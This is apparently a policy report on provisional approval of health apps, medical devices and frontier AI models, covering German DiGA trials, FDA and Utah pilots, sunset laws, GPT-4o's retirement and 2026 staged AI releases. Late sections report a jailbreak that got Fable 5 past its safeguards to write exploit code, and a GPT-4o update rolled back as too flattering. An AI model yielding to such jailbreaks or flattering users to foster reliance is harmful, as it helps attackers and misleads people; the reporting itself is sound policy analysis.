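Health apps can log every session, so they should easily provide the usage figures that are missing for some robotaxi fleets. Learning whether an app helps anyone is harder. The longest record comes from Germany. In 2020 it became the first country to include such apps in standard care, according to *DiGA-Report 2025* by Meskendahl and Bachmann, published by the app makers' association. DiGA is the German abbreviation for these reimbursable apps.

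### How an app gets listed in Germany

BfArM, the regulator, has three months to review an application. It checks the app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of a positive healthcare effect. If only the final proof of benefit is missing, the app can enter on trial for 12 months, provided its maker can show plausible signs that the app helps. The maker can extend the trial to 24 months only if it applies with reasons and BfArM approves, according to BVMed, the German medical technology association.

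BfArM's president, Karl Broich, writes in a foreword to the makers' report that permanently listed apps have consistently come with randomised trials. Medicare often set a lower standard under CED, where a registry without a comparison group could be enough.

The maker sets its own price for the first year. Price caps begin only after 2,000 activations, and they do not apply to apps whose main function relies on AI. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but insurers cannot negotiate it until the trial ends. If the trial runs longer than a year, insurers keep paying the maker's price and claim back the difference later.

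### What became of the 60 apps on trial

By the end of 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps. Only 14 entered with proof of benefit, and the other 60 entered provisionally. According to GKV-Spitzenverband, 34 of those 60 became permanent, 16 were removed and 10 were still provisional. About one in five of the 34 became permanent only with a narrower scope.

Meskendahl and Bachmann report a success rate of nearly 70 per cent, because they count the 34 successes against the 50 trials that had ended. The insurers emphasise that only 19 per cent of all apps could prove a benefit at the start. Both figures are correct, but the most important figure for a provisional category is the share of completed trials that ended in removal, which was 32 per cent. Among the accelerated drug approvals that had reached an outcome by the end of 2024, the equivalent share was about 19 per cent. Seven CED programmes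 ended, none of them because studies had found harm or no benefit.

The German rule probably explains much of the difference. If the manufacturer does not supply proof by the deadline, removal is the expected result, and BfArM does not have to show that the app is useless. Removing an app is also easier than removing a cancer drug, because few patients would fear for their lives without it. But, as with orthopy, removal does not mean that anyone detected a harm. The app's study may have been too small or recruited too slowly.

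The deadline was less effective at keeping trials on schedule. Trials lasted 20 months on average. Of the 34 apps that became permanent, only four did so within 12 months, and half took 24 months or longer. BVMed blames a shortage of doctors and therapists with time to take part in studies, and requirements that are very high or hard to predict. It says BfArM's practice sometimes departs from its published guide. Even so, most apps got a decision within two years, whereas the CED programmes that graduated took 4 to 12 years.

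### The cost of failed trials

When an app fails its trial, the insurers lose the first year's payments, as they did with orthopy. They may also be unable to collect what the maker owes them for later months. The table gives GKV-Spitzenverband's figures to the end of 2025. The last two amounts may overlap with the first two.

| What insurers paid or are owed | Amount | Can they recover it? |
|---|---|---|
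| First-year payments above the average negotiated price, all apps | €56 million | No |
| Later payments above that price, all apps | €63 million | Yes, if the maker can pay |
| First-year payments for the 16 removed apps | About €7.5 million | No |
| Claims at risk for removed apps | Over €25 million | Only in part, if makers are insolvent |

Nine makers had filed for insolvency by then, which is a reason to ask for a deposit before a trial begins. Manufacturers' prices had ranged from €119 to €2,077.40. For the 40 apps with a negotiated price, the average fell from €552 to €227, usually for 90 days of use. The old and new prices are not always directly comparable. The most expensive app, levidex, went from €2,077.40 to €247.81, but the first price was for a one-off licence and the second is for 90 days.

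BVMed complains that the insurers never compare these losses with their total spending. The insurers had spent about €400 million on the apps by the end of 2025, so the unrecoverable first-year payments for removed apps come to roughly 2 per cent of the total. That is less than half a million euros for each failed app, which may not cover the cost of a randomised trial. The claims at risk are more serious, at over 6 per cent of total spending.

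GKV-Spitzenverband wants to abolish the trial listing. The makers reply that most successful apps depended on it, since 34 of the 48 permanent apps entered that way. Some makers might have found other funding and run their studies first, so those apps may not have needed public money before they had proof. But much of the insurers' complaint is about price, which lawmakers could fix without ending the trials. GKV-Spitzenverband also proposes applying the negotiated price from the first day, which would remove most of the later claims.

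### The sinCephalea case

BfArM provisionally listed sinCephalea, an app meant to prevent migraines, in October 2022. After 24 months, it concluded that the maker had not proved a benefit and removed the app from the list. The maker went to court, and in urgent proceedings a social court ordered BfArM to list the app provisionally again. Insurers therefore had to resume paying for it at the price the maker had set, €690.

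The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, while the court case was still pending. The insurers estimate they could be owed over €10 million for this app alone and expect to lose most or all of it. On 22 January 2026, a higher court's decision finally took the app off the list, 15 months after BfArM first removed it.

BfArM had a clear ground for removing the app, a missed deadline for proof, but an interim court order brought it back. Such an order protects a company from losing its business before the case is heard, and does not mean that the court thinks the app works. But insurers, who had no say in the price and little hope of a refund, bore the cost of the delay. The worked example above treated removal as final when it assigned a product a chance of removal. If an appeal restores access, the loss continues in the meantime, even if the regulator eventually wins.

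Adding sinCephalea to the earlier removals makes 17 removals in 51 completed trials, or one in three.

### How good is the evidence for the apps that stayed?

A systematic review by Sippli, Deckert and colleagues (2025), *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*, covers 23 published studies of 21 apps. The studies found positive effects throughout, but the reviewers judged the risk of bias to be high. Broich, who summarises the review in Meskendahl and Bachmann's report, adds that the studies varied widely in design, in what they measured and in how long they lasted.

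Randomisation removes one source of bias but leaves others. Patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it, but people told to wait for an app know they don't have it. If the study then asks both groups to rate their own depression or pain, hope and disappointment can affect the answers. Some people also stop using the app and never complete the final questionnaire, and those who remain may be the ones it helped. A review that finds benefits in every study is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially because the makers needed a positive result to stay in the directory.

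Sixteen apps failed to meet the standard for permanent listing, so a listing still has some value. The German scheme seems to be good at getting companies to produce a controlled study, but rather less good at ensuring that the study is persuasive.

Patients may not know which apps have passed their trial. GKV-Spitzenverband says some makers advertise apps still on trial as having clinically confirmed effectiveness. Calling a product provisional is much less useful if its users don't know it is provisional.

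France also gives temporary coverage to digital devices, and had covered four by the end of 2025, all for monitoring patients remotely. South Korea offers provisional reimbursement for a maximum of three to five years while makers gather evidence.

### The US pilot for unauthorised devices

In the United States, the FDA is trying a looser arrangement through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which lets selected makers offer digital health devices that the agency has not authorised. The FDA uses enforcement discretion, which means it agrees not to enforce certain requirements against a particular maker. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out the terms.

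The agreement covers a device only when clinicians or companies use it within ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model for chronic conditions. ACCESS pays digital health companies according to how their patients fare, rather than for each service (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). To sell the device for the same purpose outside ACCESS, the maker needs the usual authorisation.

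The FDA plans to choose up to about ten US device makers in each of four areas. Two cover earlier and later stages of heart, kidney and metabolic disease, and the other two cover chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety. The FDA excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients and requires a clinician to supervise the treatment.

Makers that the FDA is considering can expect questions about safety, likely benefit and how they will manage risks. The FDA suggests that they propose performance goals, a statistical plan and a date for applying for ordinary authorisation. It also suggests that they propose interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events, new risks and whether the work is on schedule.

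TEMPO therefore has most of the parts of a provisional category, but the FDA settles the details with each manufacturer. It sets no common end date, but "expects" participants to apply for authorisation eventually and discusses the timing with each of them. That flexibility suits a small pilot of very different products, though arrangements with no fixed end date can last a long time, as happened under CED.

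Removing a device could be simpler under TEMPO than under most of the medical schemes, because the device never receives an approval that the FDA would have to withdraw. The agency could start enforcing the law again, which would put the maker in the same position as any other company selling an unauthorised device. It is less clear whether the FDA would do this once thousands of Medicare patients were using the device.

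Under the pilot, a maker can ask the FDA not to enforce the rules on informed consent and ethics board review, and the FDA decides case by case. Following these rules takes time and can exclude the patients researchers most want to learn about. But patients have a strong claim to be told when their treatment is also a test of an unauthorised device.

### Who has joined, and what have they found?

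FDA (2026) announced the first participant on 22 July. It chose Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, for a programme that gives patients data and AI-generated insights about their blood sugar. By 21 August three more companies had joined, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*:

- SonderMind is creating an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety, for use alongside therapy or medication.
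- Limbic's product, Unpacked, has an AI voice agent deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety.
- Cadence's software helps doctors and specialist nurses adjust blood pressure medication.

Limbic's and Cadence's products use generative AI, for which the FDA had no formal device guidance in August. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, describes Unpacked as apparently the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the US under such a pilot with the FDA's knowledge.

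Limbic's inclusion also shows that the exclusion depends on what counts as a serious risk. People with significant depression sometimes think about suicide, and a voice agent that handled such a conversation badly could do grave harm. The FDA presumably decided that clinical supervision and the maker's safeguards reduce the risk enough. That may be right, but the exclusion then rests on a judgement about the whole service, which will have to be checked against data from the pilot.

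The pilot had barely begun to produce data by late 2026. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not evaluated whether the selected devices work for the purposes being tested. If Dexcom reports every six months from its selection, its first report is due in January 2027. Limbic already has seven peer-reviewed papers, but Innolitics found that the other three companies had published little about their study designs.

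The study designs will matter because, without a comparison group, a device can meet a performance goal even if it doesn't help patients. For example, a maker might promise that 60 per cent of its patients will have lower blood pressure after six months. Patients tend to join when a reading is unusually high, so their next reading is likely to be lower whether or not the device works. Under ACCESS, companies also earn more when patients improve, which gives them a reason to prefer patients who would improve anyway.

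The scheme also misses products that never needed the FDA's permission, because a provisional category collects evidence only about products whose makers have to enter it. MedTech Dive notes that some kinds of AI feature fall outside the agency's review, and mentions a generative AI feature that Dexcom added to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024.

### Letting AI prescribe in Utah

Utah has gone further than TEMPO in reducing supervision of individual decisions. It had already let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In a second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

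Human oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

This is a sensible way to limit harm from common mistakes. If the AI made a serious error in one case in 50, there would be about an 87 per cent chance of at least one such error among the first 100 patients, and a physician could stop the prescription before the patient received it. Rare errors are harder to detect. By the rule of three, 100 cases without a serious error are consistent with an error rate as high as 3 per cent, and 500 with a rate as high as 0.6 per cent.

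A scheme like this needs a standard of performance as well as a count of patients. The software could reach its 100th patient after writing many bad prescriptions, so the scheme should state in advance how many errors would keep physician review in place. The most useful result would be the share of prescriptions that physicians rejected or would have written differently, with their reasons. Physicians' agreement is an imperfect measure, because a busy doctor may approve whatever the software suggests.

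By early December the Nolla pilot was only two months old. Acne treatments often take that long to show an effect, so it was too soon to judge whether patients' skin had improved. But the company and the state could publish the physicians' decisions on the first 100 patients within weeks.

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for testing with real people. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in real conditions for up to six months before sale, and the test can be extended once by up to six months. The developer must submit a plan to the national authority, generally obtain participants' informed consent, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act set a general start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for these systems until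 as late as December 2027. Article 60 applies to specific uses of AI listed in the Act and does not cover the release of a general-purpose model as such.

### When the product changes during the study

Unlike a drug tablet, which stays the same throughout its trial, an app may change every few weeks. Over the 20 months of an average German trial, its maker might rewrite the exercises, redesign the reminders and replace the model that generates its advice. By the end, patients may be using a version that nobody in the study tried.

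Updating an app can greatly weaken the evidence about its safety. Suppose 3,000 people use a health app and none suffers a serious harm. If the app stayed the same, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of harm at 0.1 per cent. If six versions each had 500 users, the upper bound for the current version, based on its own users alone, is 0.6 per cent. Researchers can pool all 3,000 users only if they have reason to think that the versions are equally safe, which is often what they are trying to find out.

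Freezing the software during the study would solve the statistical problem but create others. The maker could not improve the app when users ran into trouble, and it would have to make exceptions for security repairs. A product that runs on another company's AI model may change anyway if the supplier updates or withdraws that model.

US device makers favour getting changes approved in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, asked the FDA to use such plans for generative AI devices (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The method works best for changes the maker can foresee, such as retraining a program on more scans of the same kind.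 A useful plan is harder to write for a new language model whose behaviour may differ in ways nobody has thought to test.

One advantage software has over drugs is that a maker can give an update to a randomly chosen half of its users and leave the others on the old version for a few weeks. If complaints, missed warnings or hospital visits rise only in the first group, the update is the likely cause. This comparison takes little work once the app records the version with each session, and the maker can repeat it with every important update. It would detect a sudden decline much sooner than a study of the app as a whole, though it would still miss harms that are rare or slow to appear.

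### What usage data leave out

Germany is now requiring app makers to report data from their apps regularly. The draft ordinance on continuous measurement took effect on 1 February 2026, and the plan was for makers to begin sending their figures to BfArM in April 2027. Part of each app's price will depend on performance, 20 per cent according to Meskendahl and Bachmann.

Both the insurers and the makers dislike the new duty. GKV-Spitzenverband expects it to add bureaucracy without producing any new knowledge. The makers object that it requires a lot of data on how often people use an app and too little on whether the app achieves its purpose. They also worry that extra questionnaires could disrupt treatment, particularly for vulnerable patients.

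Their main objection is partly valid. Usage logs don't show why someone keeps using an app or stops. Someone with insomnia may stop opening a sleep app because it was useless, or because they now sleep well. Someone else may open an anxiety app every day because it helps, or because they have become dependent on it for reassurance. But patients also report on their health under the ordinance, and their answers could at least show where a proper study is needed.

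Like the performance goals in TEMPO, patients' own reports are hard to interpret without a comparison group. In a German registry of rheumatology patients, 51 per cent of app users said their symptoms had improved, but some of them might have improved without the app.

Doctors and insurers had issued 1.9 million prescriptions and approvals for apps by the end of 2025, but patients activated only 82 per cent of them. Dividing reported harms by that total would make the apps look safer than they were. The makers can count active users more exactly than the insurers, whose totals do not link an app to a patient's diagnosis or show whether one person used several apps.

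## Do provisional products become hard to remove?

Provisional products do get withdrawn, but a product can become harder to withdraw the longer it stays available, as people use it, earn revenue from it and come to rely on it. This is called entrenchment. The table compares outcomes in three schemes, using figures from Zeitler and colleagues for CED, Liu and colleagues for cancer drugs and GKV-Spitzenverband for German apps.

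| Scheme | Total | Still provisional | Made permanent | Withdrawn | Withdrawn as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CED programmes, 2005–2022 | 27 | 21 (78%) | 4 (15%) | 2 (7%) | 2 of 6 |
| Accelerated approvals of cancer drugs, 2013–2017 | 46 | 7 (15%) | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 10 of 39 |
| German apps listed on trial, 2020–2025 | 60 | 10 (17%) | 34 (57%) | 16 (27%) | 16 of 50 |

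In all three schemes, between a quarter and a third of decisions were withdrawals, but this similarity means little. CMS's two revocations did not stop regional contractors from paying. Every cancer approval had had at least five years to reach an outcome, while the other two rows include programmes and apps that had barely started. The units also differ, since a cancer approval covers one use of one drug and a listing covers one company's app, but a CED programme can cover a whole class of treatment from several makers.

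Larger samples of cancer drugs give similar results. Tibau and colleagues found that 19 per cent of 167 approvals granted between 1992 and 2022 had been withdrawn by August 2024. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that 18 per cent of 90 approvals were withdrawn.

A withdrawal rate alone does not show whether a regulator withdrew the right products, since one choosing at random could also withdraw 22 per cent. Of the 46 cancer approvals, 20 showed a benefit, including 14 that lengthened survival, and the FDA made all 20 permanent, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Most Cancer Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval Do Not Improve Survival*. The FDA therefore does not seem to have withdrawn any drug that had shown a benefit.

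The other 19 decisions concerned drugs that had not shown a benefit, and ten of those (53 per cent) ended in withdrawal. This is a rough guide to the removal chance. In the earlier worked example, with a detection chance of 0.8, a removal chance of 0.53 makes the pilot worth about +2.6, barely better than a ban. But a drug with no proven benefit is not necessarily harmful, and a regulator might act more readily on clear evidence of harm.

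### How entrenchment works

People usually mind losing something they already use more than never having had it. Before a release, most of the people who would benefit don't know who they are, but afterwards they can organise. Germany's removals provide little evidence of this, because few patients used the apps involved. Half of the 16 removed apps earned €260,000 or less in their first year, which at their prices probably means fewer than a thousand prescriptions each. It would probably be much harder to remove an app as widely used as Oviva Direkt, a permanently listed obesity app that patients activated about 307,000 times in 2025.

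A company can use revenue from a product to fight its removal. The maker of sinCephalea, for example, could keep charging insurers while it fought the app's removal in court. Companies can also spend the revenue on attracting users. GKV-Spitzenverband complains that German app makers, unlike makers of prescription drugs, may advertise to patients. Some app makers also work with telemedicine platforms, where a patient fills in a short questionnaire and then gets the necessary certificate from a doctor by video.

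Professional habits also make products harder to remove. Hospitals buy equipment and train staff, and doctors get used to offering a treatment. Doctors have implanted many defibrillators outside professional guidelines, which shows how far practice can go beyond the evidence. But it is hard to tell whether doctors keep offering a treatment out of habit or because they sincerely believe it works.

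The burden of proof can also shift once a product is on sale. The company had to show that the product deserved approval, but uncertainty can now count against the regulator, who has to justify removing it. Makena's maker relied on this when it argued that the drug might still help some women. The law can prevent the shift, as it does for German apps, and so can an advance agreement like the one for flubendiamide.

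Finally, an official who withdraws a product may have to admit that allowing it was a mistake, and extending the trial postpones that. This motive is plausible but hard to document, because no agency would give embarrassment as its reason. Calling the first decision provisional should make withdrawal less embarrassing, since the agency never claimed to be sure.

Companies have their own reason to avoid conclusive studies. Zeitler and colleagues say that potential sponsors of CED studies worry that a "failure" could end all Medicare coverage of a treatment, or even cast doubt on its FDA approval.

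### Do expiry dates change outcomes?

Legislatures have long used sunset clauses, which end a law or an agency on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if lawmakers do nothing. Because passing any law takes so much effort, that difference can decide whether a law stays in force.

In one of Gersen's examples, the US Congress voted in 2006 to renew most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the security law it had passed after the September 11 attacks. In another, it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, despite proposals to make the ban permanent. An expiry date therefore tests whether a law still has enough political support, which may depend little on whether the law works.

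Gersen nevertheless recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, because lawmakers can use what they have learned when they decide on renewal. Kysar (2011) disagrees, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that expiry dates seldom give lawmakers better information and that they let interest groups seek favours at each renewal. More than a hundred US tax provisions had expiry dates at the start of this century, and Congress renewed some of the most important at the end of 2010.

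However, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied had expired, contrary to the common view that such laws persist. He found little evidence that they had improved regulation. Some temporary laws are still extended out of habit. Shomrim's *The political turmoil* describes a committee discussing yet another extension of a 2011 provision that lets local authorities charge a security levy. One member of parliament told her colleagues to "just make it a permanent provision and stop pretending".

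Texas has reviewed its agencies under a sunset law since 1977. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, after which the state abolished 42 agencies and programmes entirely and another 54 after transferring their work elsewhere. That is about one abolition for every six reviews, though the state can review the same agency more than once. The threat of abolition is much weaker for an agency the state needs. When lawmakers failed to renew the transport department in 2009, they had to hold a special session to save it, according to the Texas Comptroller.

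Even an agency that survives a sunset review may change to do so. The Mercatus Center describes these reviews as a bargaining tool that gives legislatures influence over agencies. This effect may fade. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study of about 60 years of data from US states, in which the economic gains tapered off around five years after a state adopted a sunset law, possibly because agencies learned how to survive reviews. The study's main estimate, that sunset laws raise income per person by about 27 per cent within ten years, is too large to take at face value, and it shrinks when the researchers leave out poorly matched states.

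This suggests that an end date for a provisional product works best when few people depend on the product and the company must supply something specific to keep it available. The German apps usually met both conditions. Many people might depend on a widely used AI model, and its company would have to supply something specific only if the rules required it.

### Endless trials and expensive data

Some provisional products stay in use because no one makes a final decision about them. Zeitler and colleagues note that when a CED programme stalls, patients are either missing out on a useful treatment or still receiving a harmful one. Early accelerated approvals had a similar problem. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, the approvals granted between 1992 and 2001 that were later withdrawn had lasted a median of 10.4 years.

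Trials in Germany have not always stayed within the legal limit either. Levidex, the most expensive app, was on trial for 29 months before it became permanent, five months longer than the law allows. While a product earns money on trial, its maker loses little by waiting for results and could lose all of that income if they are bad.

Requirements to collect data can also entrench companies. A study costs about the same whoever runs it, so a €2 million study would take 10% of yearly revenue at a company that earns €20 million, but 0.1% at one that earns €2 billion. If the smaller company drops out, the larger one has one less competitor, even if its own product later fails.

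The contrast between defibrillators and home oxygen under CED fits this idea, but the medical evidence is only suggestive. In Germany, four apps account for about 52 per cent of all activations, but GKV-Spitzenverband attributes the rapid growth of a few apps mainly to marketing. In frontier AI, a data requirement that the leading developers could easily meet might keep out a university or a small company.

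### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Many paying customers objected, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest. About 13 per cent described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a protest are unlikely to be typical users. Attachment also seems to vary by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent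 of the English posts.

Naito argues that attachment shortens the time in which anyone can still change a model for safety reasons. A sample of 150 posts cannot establish that, but there had been safety concerns of this kind about GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update because it made the model too flattering, and later said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If emotional dependence is the harm, the users worst affected may also be the most opposed to removing the model.

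OpenAI then restricted GPT-4o without removing it. In September 2025 the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, no matter which model the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users got about two weeks' warning, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice", according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. Wu collected 61,846 protest posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that they peaked around the February retirement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users built their own versions of the model. OpenAI still retired it, so the August protest had delayed its removal by about six months.

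By then the company had much less to lose. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve newer models' personalities. A regulator acting on a safety problem might have no replacement to offer. It would also want to act while many people were still using the model, so the reversal in August is probably a better guide to the pressure it would face.

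### Businesses that depend on one model

A business that builds its software and staff routines around how one model behaves may have to test everything again when the model changes. Patel (2026), a customer of Microsoft's cloud service, asked in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* whether a model would be retired, because he needed to replace it "before my prod goes down".

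Developers soften the removal of models for business customers. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations a limited transition period on some older models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept versions available to other companies' software. This is reasonable when a model is merely old, but if the model is dangerous, a long transition leaves people exposed to it. Business customers may also be the ones using it for the riskiest tasks.

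### Switching off a model and recalling its weights

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut off access within hours. This makes it technically easier to remove than a drug already in people's homes or a pesticide already in a river.

Published weights are different because the developer cannot recall them. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model and pass on copies, even if the developer deletes the original files. A government could forbid companies to offer the model, which would reduce ordinary use but do little to stop a criminal from running a private copy.

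In the worked example, if the product has no chance of being removed, the pilot is worth −60.6, slightly worse than releasing the product without a pilot. Even that figure assumes the pilot stays at 1 per cent of full scale, a limit nobody can enforce once the model's weights are public. An authority that wants a real choice about whether to remove the model would have to make it while the model is still hosted.

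Developers also tend to retire hosted models before they can become entrenched as Makena did. According to Wu, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1, one of the models OpenAI had made warmer in response to the protests, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o.

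ChatGPT itself has lasted, and so has some of what users liked about GPT-4o, because OpenAI built more warmth into its successors. Permissions may also outlast individual models. If businesses get used to letting AI models act on their own in company computer systems, they will probably give each new model the same access as the last. An authority that tracked only individual models could then see each one withdrawn within two years and miss that the risky use had continued.

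## Which frontier AI releases are already provisional?

Staged releases of AI models are usually the developer's choice, but in 2026 the US government began to influence who got access first and how long everyone else had to wait. Most of these releases limited access, but hardly any required anyone to collect evidence, and none set a date for deciding what the evidence meant.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text, and instead published the weights in four stages. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted in the blog post *Staged release*, it released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in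 November.

OpenAI wanted to know whether people and software could recognise machine-written text, and what biases the text contained, so in May it published outputs from all four versions for researchers to study. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

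The finding about misuse was weak evidence because OpenAI could not see what people did with the weights they had downloaded. It also could not recall the weights, so its only real decision at each stage was whether to publish the next version. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit fits this situation, except that in their model a regulator sets the cap, whereas OpenAI set its own. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight, though he thinks the caution was reasonable at the time.

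Companies now host most of their frontier models and can record what the first users do, so in principle they can learn much more from a staged release than they could in 2019.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began using an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model inside the company on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April the company therefore released it to selected partners instead of the public, under terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities did not require this limited release.

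Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the scheme the partners joined, which began with 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and would instead test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

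Anthropic kept its promise to report early, publishing an update on 22 May that is also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). In it, Anthropic made general release of similar models conditional on "far stronger safeguards", but did not say how to measure their strength. On 9 June, 18 days later, Anthropic decided that it had these safeguards and released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stricter safeguards.

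Anthropic therefore gave the general release to a successor, much as many cancer drugs got final approval for a use other than the one originally on trial. The restricted access never formally ended. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one tier of a standing programme for security professionals.

### The June order and the Fable 5 directive

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order disclaimed any "mandatory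 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that applied export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all users.

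The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a prompt technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other developers, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

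To get the model back, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) points out that it remained unclear how Anthropic had addressed access by foreign nationals, the formal subject of the directive.

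The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn within hours, even one that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But a fast withdrawal is only useful if the finding of harm is right. If Anthropic's account is correct, this was a false alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence that would let anyone else judge.

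### GPT-5.6, the August framework and Gemini 4 Carbon

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, the first such request to a US company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, while OpenAI says only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

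GPT‑5.6 was the only limited release of 2026 whose developer published what it wanted to learn. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the largest of the three versions, states that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work. Outside experts kept trying to break the safeguards during the preview. But OpenAI gave no figure for an acceptable rate of wrongly blocked requests, and it promised general release only "in the coming weeks". It also said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default.

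The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran further tests on GPT 5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the go-ahead, and the model launched publicly on 9 July. A White House official denied any approval, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

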